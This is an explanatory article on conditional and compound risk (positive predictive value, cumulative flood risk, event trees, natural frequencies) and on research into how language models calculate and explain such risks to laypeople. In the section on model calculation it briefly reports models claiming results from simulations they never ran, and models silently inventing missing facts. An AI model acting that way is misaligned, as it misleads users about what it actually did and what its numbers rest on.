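# Training language models to explain compound and conditional risks to laypeople

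## What compound and conditional risks are

A conditional risk is the chance of one event given that another has happened, such as the chance that someone has a disease given that they tested positive. A compound risk depends on more than one event, such as the chance that a safety device and its backup both fail, or the total risk from a small yearly danger over thirty years. The rules for calculating both are old and well understood. Explaining the result is harder, because a reader with no training in statistics has to end up believing roughly what the evidence supports. Many people now put such questions to chatbots, which run on large language models, programs that generate text by predicting it piece by piece. Nobody appears to have published a study that trains a model specifically to explain these risks to laypeople, so most of the evidence on how to do it comes from related research,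 above all on the psychology of risk communication and the testing of chatbots on medical questions.

### A positive test

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people for an infection. Ten have it, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 who do not have it, 95 also test positive. One of the people screened learns that their result is positive.

Before the letter came, the best available figure for this person was the base rate, which is how common the condition is in the relevant group before any new evidence. Here it is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The letter adds a test result, and a leaflet about the test will probably describe how it performs on people whose condition doctors already know. It detects 8 infections out of 10, a sensitivity of 80%, and it wrongly flags 95 of the 990 people without the infection, a false-positive rate of about 9.6%. Both figures are conditional risks. The usual notation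 is P(A | B), read as "the probability of A given B", and it means the share of B cases that are also A cases:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

So P(positive | infected), the test's sensitivity, is 8/10. The person holding the letter needs P(infected | positive), the positive predictive value, which is the share of people with a positive test who have the infection. Both fractions have the same eight people on top, but sensitivity divides them by everyone who has the infection, while the positive predictive value divides them by everyone who tested positive, including people without the infection. The two chances are equal only if as many people test positive as have the infection, and in this clinic far more test positive. Similarly, a smoke alarm may sound in nearly every real fire and still sound more often for burnt toast. Saying "the test catches 80% of infections, so there is an 80% chance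 you have it" substitutes the sensitivity for the positive predictive value.

Each of these figures also has a reference class, the group of people or occasions that a probability refers to. The base rate of 1% applies to the 1,000 people whom the clinic screened. Someone who came in because a partner had fallen ill belongs to a group in which the infection is more common, so the same positive result should worry that person more. People belong to many groups, such as those defined by age, town or symptoms, and there is often no single correct one to use. A chatbot that answers the question in the letter has to pick one or ask the user for more details.

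### Risks that depend on more than one event

Some harms occur only if every step in a sequence happens. A house goes cold in winter if the mains power fails and the backup generator then fails too. The chance of both is the chance of the power cut multiplied by the chance that the generator fails given a power cut:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

Suppose the power fails in one winter out of 10, and the backup generator fails to start one time in 20. Multiplying the two gives a 1 in 200 risk of a cold house. This uses the generator's ordinary failure rate, so it assumes the two failures are independent, meaning that one happening doesn't change the chance of the other, or P(B | A) = P(B). But a storm that brings down the power line may also flood the shed where the generator stands. If the generator fails in one power cut out of four, the risk is 1 in 40, five times the earlier figure. Anyone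 who explains a risk of this form has to know whether the steps share a cause, which can't be worked out from the separate failure rates.

Other harms need only one cause out of several. A traveller misses a flight if the motorway jams or if the security queue runs too long. With a 10% chance of a jam and a 5% chance of a long queue, adding the two gives 15%, which is slightly too much, because it counts twice the days on which both happen. The rule subtracts the overlap:

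P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If the jam and the queue are independent, the chance of both is 0.5% and the chance of at least one is 14.5%. With a longer list of causes, it is easier to calculate the chance that none of them occurs and subtract it from 1.

The same method gives cumulative risk, the chance that something happens at least once over repeated exposures or a period of time. For n independent occasions, each with chance p, the cumulative risk is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 26% chance of flooding at least once in thirty years. Multiplying 1% by 30 gives 30%, which is close, but the same shortcut over 150 years gives an impossible 150%.

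The reference class matters even more here than with a single event. Suppose the 1% is an average over a town where one house in ten stands by the river and floods in one year out of ten, while the others never flood. Over thirty years, a riverside house has about a 96% chance of flooding and the other houses have none, so the 26% figure is wrong for every house in the town. It is also too high for the town as a whole, where only about 9.6% of houses will flood, because the same houses flood repeatedly.

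Conditional and compound risks often occur together. A patient who tests positive on two tests in a row wants to know the chance of having the disease given both results, which is a conditional risk based on two events. If the same thing can cause a false positive on both tests, such as a harmless antibody that both react to, the results are not independent given the patient's true condition, and the second positive is weaker evidence than it seems.

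### What people do with a personal risk number

Absolute risk is the chance that something happens, and relative risk is the ratio of one group's chance to another's. An online calculator in the Dutch national prevention programme for heart disease, diabetes and kidney disease might show a user a risk of 14%, next to 10% for someone of the same age without risk factors. The relative risk is 1.4, so a headline could truthfully call the user's risk "40% higher". The absolute difference is 4 people in every 100. A reader who sees only the relative figure cannot tell whether the danger is common or rare.

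Damman, Bogaerts and colleagues (2017), in *How lay people understand and make sense of personalized disease risk information*, watched 16 people use that calculator on themselves. The participants were between 45 and 65, half had been to college or university, and 10 reported inadequate health literacy. An eye tracker followed their gaze as they read the result. They then filled in a blank copy of the results page from memory and were interviewed for half an hour. The page gave the same risk as a percentage, a frequency such as "14 of 100", a bar graph and a verbal label such as "slightly elevated". Fourteen participants remembered the percentage, six the frequency, five the label, and one the statement about visiting a doctor. The risk was cumulative over seven years, and one woman with a risk of 5% wrote it down as 5 out of 7. Four people whose label had been "slightly elevated" remembered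 "small" or "light", which loses the comparison with other people that "elevated" makes.

Participants who remembered their percentage did not always believe it. Those with risks between 12% and 23% tended to consider them low and not worry, although doctors would take such figures seriously. Damman and colleagues suspect that the bar graph contributed, because a risk of 15% or 20% sits near the bottom of a scale that runs to 100%. Mostly, people judged their risk by what they already believed. A 58-year-old woman with a 12% risk said the figure meant nothing to her because she lived healthily and was never ill. Others reasoned from family history, or from stress, which the calculator did not cover. They were curious how their peers had scored but barely looked at the comparison figure on the page. The study cannot show how common these reactions are, because its 16 participants, 13 of them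 women, were volunteers who had answered an advertisement about health websites. Nobody asked them what they believed beforehand, and some may have left the frequency blank because it repeated the percentage. The calculator was also a fixed page, whereas a chatbot could have asked the 58-year-old woman why she thought the number did not apply to her. Still, the study gives good reason not to treat correct recall of a number as proof of understanding.

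Her reliance on a lifetime without illness fits a wider distinction. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) separates learning about a danger from descriptions, such as statistics and warnings, from learning about it by living through events. The best evidence comes from gambling experiments. Offered a choice between losing 3 for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32, most people who read the odds accept the certain loss. People who learn the odds by clicking buttons and watching the outcomes mostly choose the gamble. People choose as if they give rare events more weight than their probability warrants after reading a description, and less after experience. When the rare event had a probability of 5% or lower, choices differed between the two ways of learning by 13.3 percentage points on average.

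Findings about small bets may not apply to kidney disease. People in the gambling experiments who read a description tended to give the rare event too much weight, but the Dutch participants also read a description and played their risk down. Their risks of 12% to 23% were not especially rare, though, and they had decades of good health to weigh against one line on a screen. A chatbot can supply only descriptions, so its readers will also weigh what it tells them against their own experience.

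### How developers train a language model

Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the developer feeds the model a very large amount of text and adjusts its internal numbers, often billions of them, so that it assigns a higher probability to the word or word fragment that comes next. The model can then continue almost any passage, including a mistaken account of a test result, because the text it learned from contains many such mistakes. Next, the developer trains it on questions paired with good replies, which teach it to respond in a certain way. In the stage after that, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, each answer receives a numerical score called a reward, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The reward may come from people who rate the answers, from a second model that predicts their ratings, or from an automatic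 check, such as whether the final number is right. The model improves at whatever earns the reward. An answer to the positive-test question could contain the correct percentage and please the person rating it, yet still leave a patient with the wrong idea, and training won't correct that failure unless the reward measures it.

### How many people ask chatbots about health

*Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports Pew Research Center figures showing that 49% of American adults have used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024. In a June 2026 Pew survey of 3,488 US adults, 34% said they used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). A quarter of all adults used them to find out what was causing symptoms, 22% to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis,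 20% to understand lab results and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Other surveys worded the question differently and found somewhat lower figures. A poll by KFF, a health-policy research organisation, found that 32% of adults had used chatbots for health information in the past year (*1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information*, 2026). West Health (2026), working with the pollster Gallup in the last three months of 2025, found that one in four had.

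Worldwide figures come mainly from OpenAI's own counts. More than 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health by July 2026, up from 230 million in January, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages were about healthcare. The person asking is often not the person at risk. EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* gives an OpenAI estimate of more than 40 million US messages a week in October 2026 about healthcare for someone else. A model that assumes the user's age is the patient's will start from the wrong base rate. Medical records could supply some of the missing facts, and OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that eligible US users could connect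 theirs to ChatGPT.

None of these counts lists questions about conditional or compound risk separately, though lab results and unexplained symptoms must prompt many of them. Among the chatbot health users in the Pew survey, 47% called the information extremely or very helpful and another 48% called it somewhat helpful, but these ratings don't measure whether users understood their risk correctly. KFF found that most people who use social media or AI for health information are confident they can tell true information from false, and suggests that this may be why few of them check it with a doctor or another source.

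## Working out the risk before explaining it

Someone about to buy a house near a river might ask a chatbot how likely the house is to flood. The question has no single numerical answer until the outcome, the group of houses and the period are specified. The outcome could be a wet garden or water above the living-room floor. The group could be every house in the town or only those at the same height above the river. The period could be next winter or the thirty years of a mortgage. In the town described above, the probability ranges from 1% for an average house over one year to 96% for a riverside house over thirty.

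With the outcome, group and period fixed, the next step is to draw an event tree, a diagram of the possible sequences of events with a probability at each branch. The branches leaving any one point have to cover every possibility, so their probabilities add up to 100%. Each probability is conditional on everything earlier on the same path, as the chain rule requires:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

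Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that whole sequence, and adding the results for all paths that end in the same outcome gives the total chance of that outcome. The tree for the clinic's screening programme first separates the 1% of people who have the infection from the 99% who do not, then separates positive from negative results. The path through infection to a positive result has a chance of 1% × 80%, or 0.8%. The path to a false positive has a chance of 99% × 9.6%, or 9.5%. The total chance of a positive result is 10.3%, and the infection path makes up about 8% of that total, so a person who tests positive has about an 8% chance of having the infection.

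Each branch also needs a note on whether its number was measured, estimated or assumed. If the clinic guessed its base rate, the 8% is a guess too, even if the manufacturer measured the test's accuracy carefully.

### Thirty years of flood risk

As worked out earlier, a house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 26% chance of flooding at least once in 30 years (1 − 0.99³⁰). A tree that forks each year into "flood" and "no flood" gives the same result. After 30 years it has more than a billion paths, and the only one without a flood has a 74% chance. In *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, a study of weather displays for pilots, Parmar and Thomas (2020) give the same formula and explain why it fails for thunderstorms. Storm cells move together, so a pilot cannot treat their risks as independent, and the total risk along a route has to come from a forecasting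 model.

Flood years can be linked too. Suppose a flood damages the river bank and raises the next year's chance of a flood to 20%, while the long-run average stays at 1%. The same number of floods then clusters into fewer spells, and the chance of at least one flood in thirty years drops to about 22%. In the cold house example, a shared cause raised the risk instead. Someone who ignores a shared cause will therefore underestimate the risk of a harm that needs every step to happen, and overestimate the risk of a harm that needs only one event.

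Another error is to leave out one of the ways the outcome can happen. The 1% might cover only river flooding, while heavy rain overwhelms the drains in another 0.5% of years. If the two are independent, the thirty-year risk is 36%. For the river alone, a calculator gives 26.03%, but if the 1% came from a map that sorts land into broad bands, the map supports nothing more precise than "about 1 in 4".

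### Six steps to a nomination

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, so the chance of surviving all six was 0.5⁶, or 1.6%, which he rounded to 2%. At 75% per stage, the overall chance would have been 18%, eleven times as high. Either 50% or 75% could seem a sensible guess for a single stage, but multiplying six such guesses compounds any error they share.

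Trump won the nomination, but that alone does not refute the forecast, because events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of mathematics and reasoning, offers a better check. Once Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave him about 75%. The entry accepts that a low figure in August may have been reasonable, and says the mistake was probably in the later stages.

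Jeff Kaufman's blog post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's explanation that Silver was probably picturing Trump as he seemed in August 2015 when estimating his chances of collecting delegates the following spring. The chain rule requires the probability that Trump would succeed at each stage given that he had already survived the earlier ones, and surviving them is evidence of strength.

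Some invented numbers, which are not estimates for Trump, show how much this matters. Suppose one candidate in five is strong and has a 90% chance of passing any stage, while the rest are weak and have a 40% chance. A candidate of unknown type then has a 50% chance of passing the first stage. Weak candidates mostly drop out early, so the chance of passing rises to 58% at the second stage and 87% by the sixth. The chance of passing all six is 11%, and a candidate who has passed four has a 72% chance of passing the other two. The chain rule gives the right result as long as each branch uses the probability for candidates who have reached that stage. Treating the result as the chance of winning also assumes that every stage is necessary. A candidate can do badly in an early state and still win, and a tree that leaves out that path gives too low a total.

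Silver reviewed the forecast in May 2016 and concluded, "We didn't just get unlucky" (quoted in Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*). Morris (2016) reports in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* that the main problem was that the early figures did not come from a statistical model. Silver and his colleagues had turned "subjective odds" into percentages, which made them look more precise than they were. The modern nomination process dates only from 1972, so there was little data to build a model from. The election forecaster Sam Wang agreed that Silver had lacked a model but thought that the polls and other data had pointed to Trump for a long time. *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (Wang, 2016) also discusses the suggestion that Silver should have started from 10% to 12%. A total of 12% requires an average of only 70% at each stage.

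### What models can calculate

Strong language models now do this arithmetic very well when a question supplies every branch, but this ability is recent. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) found that two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did only about as well as people on a task that required combining a base rate with other evidence. The newer studies use invented records, stock returns and textbook puzzles, so they test the calculation but not whether a layperson could follow the answer.

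In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models short sets of records, such as an inspection log for a faulty pump. In separate conversations, each model estimated the total probability of an event and every branch needed to calculate it. The total should equal the sum over the branches. On the simpler items that stated every probability, the average gap between the two was at most about 1.5 percentage points for every model. Across all items, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 points. The gaps were largest on items where words such as "usually" replaced numbers and a claim was true only if several linked statements were all true. On those items, the typical gap for Gemini 3.8 Flash would turn a probability of 50% into about 65%, and the gap for Claude Haiku 5.5 was larger.

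Many models have a reasoning mode that writes out intermediate steps before answering. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested its effect with made-up proteins. The model had to work out which of eight types a protein belonged to, given the starting probability of each type and the results of up to six experiments. Without reasoning, the models' probabilities were soon far from the correct ones. With reasoning, the newer models were almost exact, and most remaining errors were arithmetic slips.

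A harder version had no exact formula and needed a simulation. The models set the problem up correctly but sometimes reported results from simulations they had never run. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the right answer. Small models still make mistakes in plain multiplication without tools, and *Close enough?* (2026) notes that commercial chatbots often use a tool for larger sums. Calculating the 26% flood figure takes one line of code, and accounting for linked flood years takes only a few more. A chatbot should use code for long products, linked events and comparisons of several assumptions if it can run it, and should not imply that it ran a simulation if it can't.

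### Choosing the right tree

Models are much less reliable at deciding what to calculate than at calculating it. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) gave eight models, each with and without reasoning, 50 standard probability exercises and 20 counterintuitive ones. Average accuracy was 96% on the first set and 59% on the second, though the second set rarely needed harder mathematics. The best model, ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, reached 84% on the second set. Disguising a famous problem as a new story also lowered performance by more than 20% on average.

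One of their puzzles, an altered version of the Monty Hall problem, shows what goes wrong. In the original problem, a contestant who wants a car picks one of three doors, the host deliberately opens another door to reveal a sheep, and switching to the remaining door wins two times in three. In the altered version, the contestant wants one particular sheep, which the host cannot tell from the other, ordinary sheep. The host opens an unchosen door with a sheep behind it, picking at random if both unchosen doors hide sheep, and reveals the ordinary one.

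The tree has three starting branches, each with a chance of 1/3. If the contestant first picked the wanted sheep, the host must reveal the ordinary one. If the contestant picked the car, the host reveals the ordinary sheep half the time, so that path has a chance of 1/6. If the contestant picked the ordinary sheep, the host cannot reveal it. The chance that the host reveals the ordinary sheep is therefore 1/3 + 1/6, or 1/2, and in two thirds of those cases the contestant has already picked the wanted sheep. Staying is correct, but several models gave the familiar answer, "switch".

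Wrong suggestions from the user lowered accuracy further. A wrong number in the prompt cut it by 11% relative to the original score, and a convincing wrong argument written by another model cut it by 34%. Reasoning did not clearly reduce the effect. A patient may make this kind of suggestion to a chatbot after mistaking a test's sensitivity for their own chance of infection. Avena and colleagues tested models from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better. Still, the gap between routine and disguised problems is a reason to test any model on unfamiliar wording.

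Other experiments found the same weakness in other tasks. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed models a list of past cases and asked for the probability of an outcome in a new one. Frontier models in reasoning mode made no errors when each case had at most one yes-or-no feature. With five features they did make errors, most of which came from wrong probabilities. The true risk depended only on how many features were present, but the models seem to have assumed a different rule. Potash found a more specific error in a question about batteries. DeepSeek V4-Pro got every branch right but gave the success rate among batteries that had in fact charged slowly, 67%. The correct answer was the success rate if all the batteries were charged slowly, 60.5%. A patient who asks what would happen if they took a drug needs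 the second kind of answer, because the people who already take it may differ from everyone else.

Wording affects whether models follow even the simplest rule about compound events, that two things together cannot be more likely than one of them alone. *OptimismBench* (2026) found that five models broke the rule on between 0% and 10% of English items. But *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports that a model called Jev obeyed it in all 500 trials of one task and broke it in all 500 trials of an edited version.

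Contradictions become more common when questions overlap. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about future stock returns, with each question in a fresh session. One set of answers gave a small fall 40%, a small rise 38%, and "a small fall or a small rise" 82%, although the first two add up to 78%. In the model they studied most closely, questions that linked two stocks or several days increased contradictions, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase them tenfold. Filbry and colleagues found far fewer contradictions when a model gave all its probabilities in one conversation, which suggests that a chatbot should work out a whole tree within a single conversation.

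Checking a total against its branches is useful because it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. In Potash's study, answers with a large gap between the two figures had two to five times the error of answers with a small gap. But the check does not show which figure is wrong. A model's sum over its own branches was closer to the truth than its direct answer only 39% to 49% of the time, so drawing a tree does not guarantee a better number. Averaging the two figures is not a safe fix either. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) gives an example with forecasts of 40% and 50% for two events, where the first must be at least as likely as the second. Moving both to 45% helps if the true figures are 50% and 40%, but if they are 40% and 30%, it makes the first forecast wrong when it had been right. It is better to go back to the evidence for each branch.

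### When a branch is missing

Only the user knows some facts, such as whether their house is by the river or why their doctor ordered a test. Models tend to detect that facts are missing but misjudge how many. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on logic problems that lacked at least one necessary fact. The models almost never treated an incomplete problem as complete. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it, and no model picked the right pair in more than 40% of cases. They also tended to stop asking questions too early. In tasks built from clinical decision trees, the order of questions also mattered, because whether a patient's pelvic pain is acute or chronic determines which examination comes next.

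Models often guess even when they have the option to say that information is missing. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed the correct answer from medical questions and added the option "insufficient information". The models that chose this option most often did so in fewer than 40% of cases. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models filled in omitted facts without saying so 41% of the time. Such guesses are especially harmful in a risk calculation, because the final percentage looks the same whether the user supplied the base rate or the model invented it.

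Training can change this behaviour, at least on a related task. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on decisions where the prompt sometimes left out how bad a mistake would be. The correct response was then to give the probability, say what was missing and make no decision. The models learned to notice the missing information but became worse at making decisions when the prompt was complete, so the researchers used one model to check for missing information and another to decide. A missing branch, such as one of the ways a house can flood, is harder to notice because nobody has listed all the branches in advance.

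When a missing fact could change the answer substantially and the user is likely to know it, the chatbot should ask. A quick test is to calculate the total risk with a low and a high value for that fact. If the yearly flood risk could be anything from 0.5% to 2%, the thirty-year risk is between 14% and 45%, so it is well worth asking how high the house is above the river. If the user doesn't know, the chatbot should give the range and say what it depends on. A single figure may also help someone deciding whether to buy insurance, who has to act on one belief, and averaging the two ends gives about 30%. The chatbot should keep the range beside that figure, because the average alone doesn't show that a survey could settle much of the question.

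Sometimes the chatbot would have to invent even a range. Suppose nobody has ever tested the backup generator in the cold house. The risk cannot be higher than the 1 in 10 chance of a power cut, but any lower figure would depend on a guess about the generator. The chatbot can still explain that both have to fail, that one storm could cause both failures, and that running the generator under load before winter would provide some of the missing evidence.

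## Explaining a conditional risk with natural frequencies

A chatbot that correctly calculates a risk of 8% can still fail to convince a reader who has a positive result and a leaflet giving the test's sensitivity as 80%. To accept the lower figure, the reader has to see where it comes from. The explanation can use percentages or counts of people, which lead to the same answer, but people reach it much more often from counts.

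### One calculation in two forms

With percentages, the calculation uses Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

P(infected | positive) = P(infected) × P(positive | infected) / [P(infected) × P(positive | infected) + P(not infected) × P(positive | not infected)]

P(infected) is the base rate of 1%, which statisticians also call the prior probability, and P(not infected) is the other 99%. P(positive | infected) is the sensitivity, 80%, and P(positive | not infected) is the false-positive rate, 9.6%. Like the event tree, the rule divides the chance of a true positive by the total chance of a positive result. The answer is the posterior probability, meaning the probability once the evidence is in, and for a positive test it is the positive predictive value:

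(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.103 ≈ 0.078

Natural frequencies are counts obtained by following one imagined group through each branching, so that every count is part of an earlier one. The clinic's 1,000 people are such a group. With 8 true positives and 95 false ones, 103 people test positive, and 8 of those 103 have the infection, which is again 7.8%. A small table holds all the counts:

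| | Infected | Not infected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 8 | 95 | 103 |
| Negative | 2 | 895 | 897 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The same table appears in *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning*, with figures from a breast-cancer problem that the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage made famous in 1995.

The percentages are hard to use because they don't show the sizes of the groups. The 80% describes 10 people and the 9.6% describes 990, so comparing the two figures directly is misleading. To apply Bayes' rule, the reader would first have to multiply each percentage by the size of its group. The counts already include this step, so the reader doesn't have to remember the base rate and can compare the 95 false positives with the 8 true ones. There are far more false positives because there are 99 uninfected people for every infected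 one.

### Counts that bring no benefit

Writing "1 in 5" instead of 20% only changes the notation. *What are natural frequencies?* (Gigerenzer, 2011) uses this point to resolve an apparent contradiction in the medical literature. One review concluded that patients and health professionals understood natural frequencies better than probabilities, but a trial published the same year reported that natural frequencies were not the best format for describing a treatment's benefits and harms. The trial had compared statements like "2% of people who took the drug had diarrhoea" with statements like "20 in every 1,000". Each describes a single event in a single group, so there is no calculation for the counts to simplify.

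Writers can also easily spoil natural frequencies by rescaling them to a common denominator. Suppose a leaflet says that 10 in 1,000 people have the infection, that 800 in 1,000 infected people test positive, and that 96 in 1,000 uninfected people test positive. These look like counts from one group, but each describes a different hypothetical group of 1,000 people. Psychologists call them normalised frequencies, and they hide the base rate just as percentages do. A reader who compares 800 with 96 will conclude that nearly 90% of positive results are correct.

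### How many people get the right answer

Gigerenzer gave 160 gynaecologists a similar problem at the start of a training session. The base rate of breast cancer was 1%, the sensitivity of the mammogram was 90% and its false-positive rate was 9%. Among 1,000 women, about 98 would test positive and 9 of those would have cancer, so a woman who tests positive has about a 9% chance of having cancer. Yet 60% of the doctors put the chance at 80% to 90%, and another 19% put it at 1%. The session taught them to turn the rates into natural frequencies, and by the end 87% could work out the answer. The improvement came from the teaching as well as the format, and a patient who reads a chatbot's reply has not had that teaching.

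Experiments that change only the format find a smaller benefit. In Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's 1995 study, the share of correct answers rose from 16% with conditional probabilities to 46% with natural frequencies. In *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, it rose from 19.7% to 38.8%.

The broadest estimate comes from a 2017 meta-analysis in which McDowell and Jacobs pooled results from 35 articles with 9,611 participants. They estimated that 4% of people solve a problem of this kind when it uses conditional probabilities and 24% when it uses natural frequencies, so about three quarters still fail with natural frequencies. Both estimates are for a single problem with no diagram. The 95% confidence interval for the 24% estimate is 13% to 40%, and success rates with natural frequencies ranged from 2% to 90% in individual experiments.

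Some of that variation may come from wording. *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers* (Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich, 2024) reports seven experiments with 4,909 adults from a UK online panel. In the first, 3.4% of participants solved a problem about a genetic test for diabetes when it used percentages, and 1.0% did when it used natural frequencies worded as in earlier studies. With reworded natural frequencies, 11.2% solved it. On a prenatal screening problem, rewording raised the figure from 1.5% to 27.6%.

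The changes were small. The old version introduced each branch with a sentence beginning "If a person has..." or "If a person does not have..." and then gave a count of "such people". The new version dropped those sentences and put each count beside the full name of the group it came from. It introduced the false positives with "In addition to those 95 people", a cue to add the two counts. It also reworded the question to match the order of the answer. The new question made little difference on its own, so most of the benefit came from the description of the counts. Better wording did not make up for using normalised frequencies. In another experiment, 22.7% of people solved the reworded problem with natural frequencies, but only 4.3% solved a reworded version with normalised ones.

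In the diabetes problem from these experiments, the correct answer was 1.9% and the base rate was 1%. With the old wording of the natural frequencies, 84 people answered between 1% and 2%, but at least 70 of them had repeated the base rate and ignored the test. Anyone who scores a chatbot's explanations by how close readers come to the right number could mistake this error for understanding.

All of these studies asked people to solve a textbook problem. A chatbot can do the calculation for its user, so the success rates do not predict how many users would understand a finished explanation. The rates are better evidence about which presentations help people see the structure of a problem.

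### Why counts help

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage offered an evolutionary explanation. Before probability theory, people learned about risks by meeting one case after another. A doctor who mentally counts the patients with a certain symptom, and how many of those turn out to have a certain disease, ends up with natural frequencies. On this view, the mind handles such counts well because it has always received information in that form. Cosmides and Tooby went further in 1996, proposing that evolution had produced a specialised mental mechanism for frequencies.

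Some evidence fits this account. Gigerenzer reports that ten-year-olds can find a positive predictive value from natural frequencies but not from conditional probabilities. People also take more notice of base rates when they learn them from a series of cases than when they read a summary. Cosmides and Tooby's experiments are less convincing, despite their high success rates. They used normalised frequencies, and participants could also get the correct answer, 2%, by wrongly dividing the one true case by the 50 or so false positives.

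The rival explanation, called the nested-sets account, is that people succeed when they can see which group is inside which. It predicts that any presentation that makes the groups clear will help, whether or not it counts people. Girotto and Gonzalez tested this prediction in 2001 with problems about a single patient, Mary. She had a certain number of chances out of 10 of showing a symptom, and some of those chances were associated with the disease. Participants did well even though the numbers referred to one person. Brase and Hill object in *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science* (2015) that whole-number "chances" are still frequencies, since a reader can easily picture Mary taking the test 10 times. McDowell and Jacobs estimated success at 40% with natural frequencies and 19% with chances in the few studies that compared the two directly. Counting people therefore seems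 to help even when the groups are equally clear.

Studies of diagrams provide better support for the nested-sets explanation. *The Turtleback Diagram for Conditional Probability* (Yan and Davis, 2018) describes experiments by Yamagishi in which a disc divided like a roulette wheel improved understanding more than a tree diagram did. In the meta-analysis, adding a diagram to conditional probabilities raised the success rate by 22 percentage points, to about the rate for natural frequencies without a diagram. Such a large gain from a picture of percentages suggests that the mind can work with more than counts.

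Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer, in *Ecological rationality or nested sets?*, found that differences in how people think predict who succeeds with natural frequencies. Such differences should matter little if people process counts automatically, so the finding fits better with the view that they reason deliberately about sets. The counterargument is that people with stronger reasoning skills do better on almost any written problem, so the result is weak evidence about the mechanism.

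McDowell and Jacobs point out that, apart from their claims about evolution and separate systems of thought, both camps largely agree that natural frequencies make the structure clear and the calculation short. For most explanations, a writer can satisfy both by counting people and naming the larger group each time. The dispute matters more when there is no obvious population to count, as with the chance that one particular dam fails after an earthquake. A clear diagram with percentages should work there if readers only need to see the nested sets. If they also need to count, the writer should ask them to imagine 1,000 similar dams and say that the group is imaginary, because readers may otherwise think that engineers have observed 1,000 dams.

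### Setting out the numbers

The imagined group has to be large enough that every important branch contains a whole number of people. With 100 people in the clinic example, one has the infection, and the number of true positives is 0.8. Rounding gives one true positive and about 10 false positives, so the chance that someone who tests positive is infected comes out as 1 in 11, or 9%, instead of 7.8%. That may be close enough for a quick reply, but a group of 1,000 avoids the problem. The prenatal test example needed 10,000 women because only 15 in 10,000 were carrying a child with Down syndrome.

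Stating a risk for a larger group can make it seem worse. People tend to pay too little attention to the bottom number of a frequency, so 80 in 1,000 seems worse than 8 in 100. This is called denominator neglect, and a chatbot can trigger it by describing one risk per 100 people and another per 10,000. When the reader has to compare two options, both should have the same denominator. Bodemer and Gaissmaier, in *Risk Communication in Health*, give an example from prostate cancer screening. A press release announced that screening could cut prostate cancer deaths by 20%. In the trial behind it, this meant one fewer prostate cancer death for every 1,410 men screened, while 48 of the same 1,410 had unnecessary treatment. With both figures out of 1,410, a reader can weigh the benefit against the harm.

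Equal denominators are harmful when the writer applies them separately to each branch of a single calculation, as in the leaflet with three separate thousands. The safe way to equalise them is to express both kinds of positive result as shares of the original group, which preserves the relative sizes of the infected and uninfected groups. For example, 8 of the 1,000 people are infected and test positive, and 95 of the 1,000 are uninfected and test positive. Once the reader has seen that 8 of the 103 people who test positive are infected, the chatbot can restate this as "about 8 in 100 people who test positive", which is easier to compare with other risks.

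An icon array is a grid with one small figure per person, coloured by outcome. It keeps the denominator in view because it also shows everyone who is unaffected. Yan and Davis note that such pictures reduce the calculation to counting but become impractical with more realistic probabilities. A grid of 1,000 figures would still show the clinic's 103 positives clearly if they were grouped together, but 10,000 figures would be tiny on a phone. An event tree with counts at each branch takes up less space and shows the order of the steps, though the reader has to notice that positive results appear on two separate branches. McDowell and Jacobs estimated that a visual aid raised success with natural frequencies by 23 percentage points, to about 47%, but they had too few studies to tell which kind worked best. A chatbot limited to text can use a table of counts.

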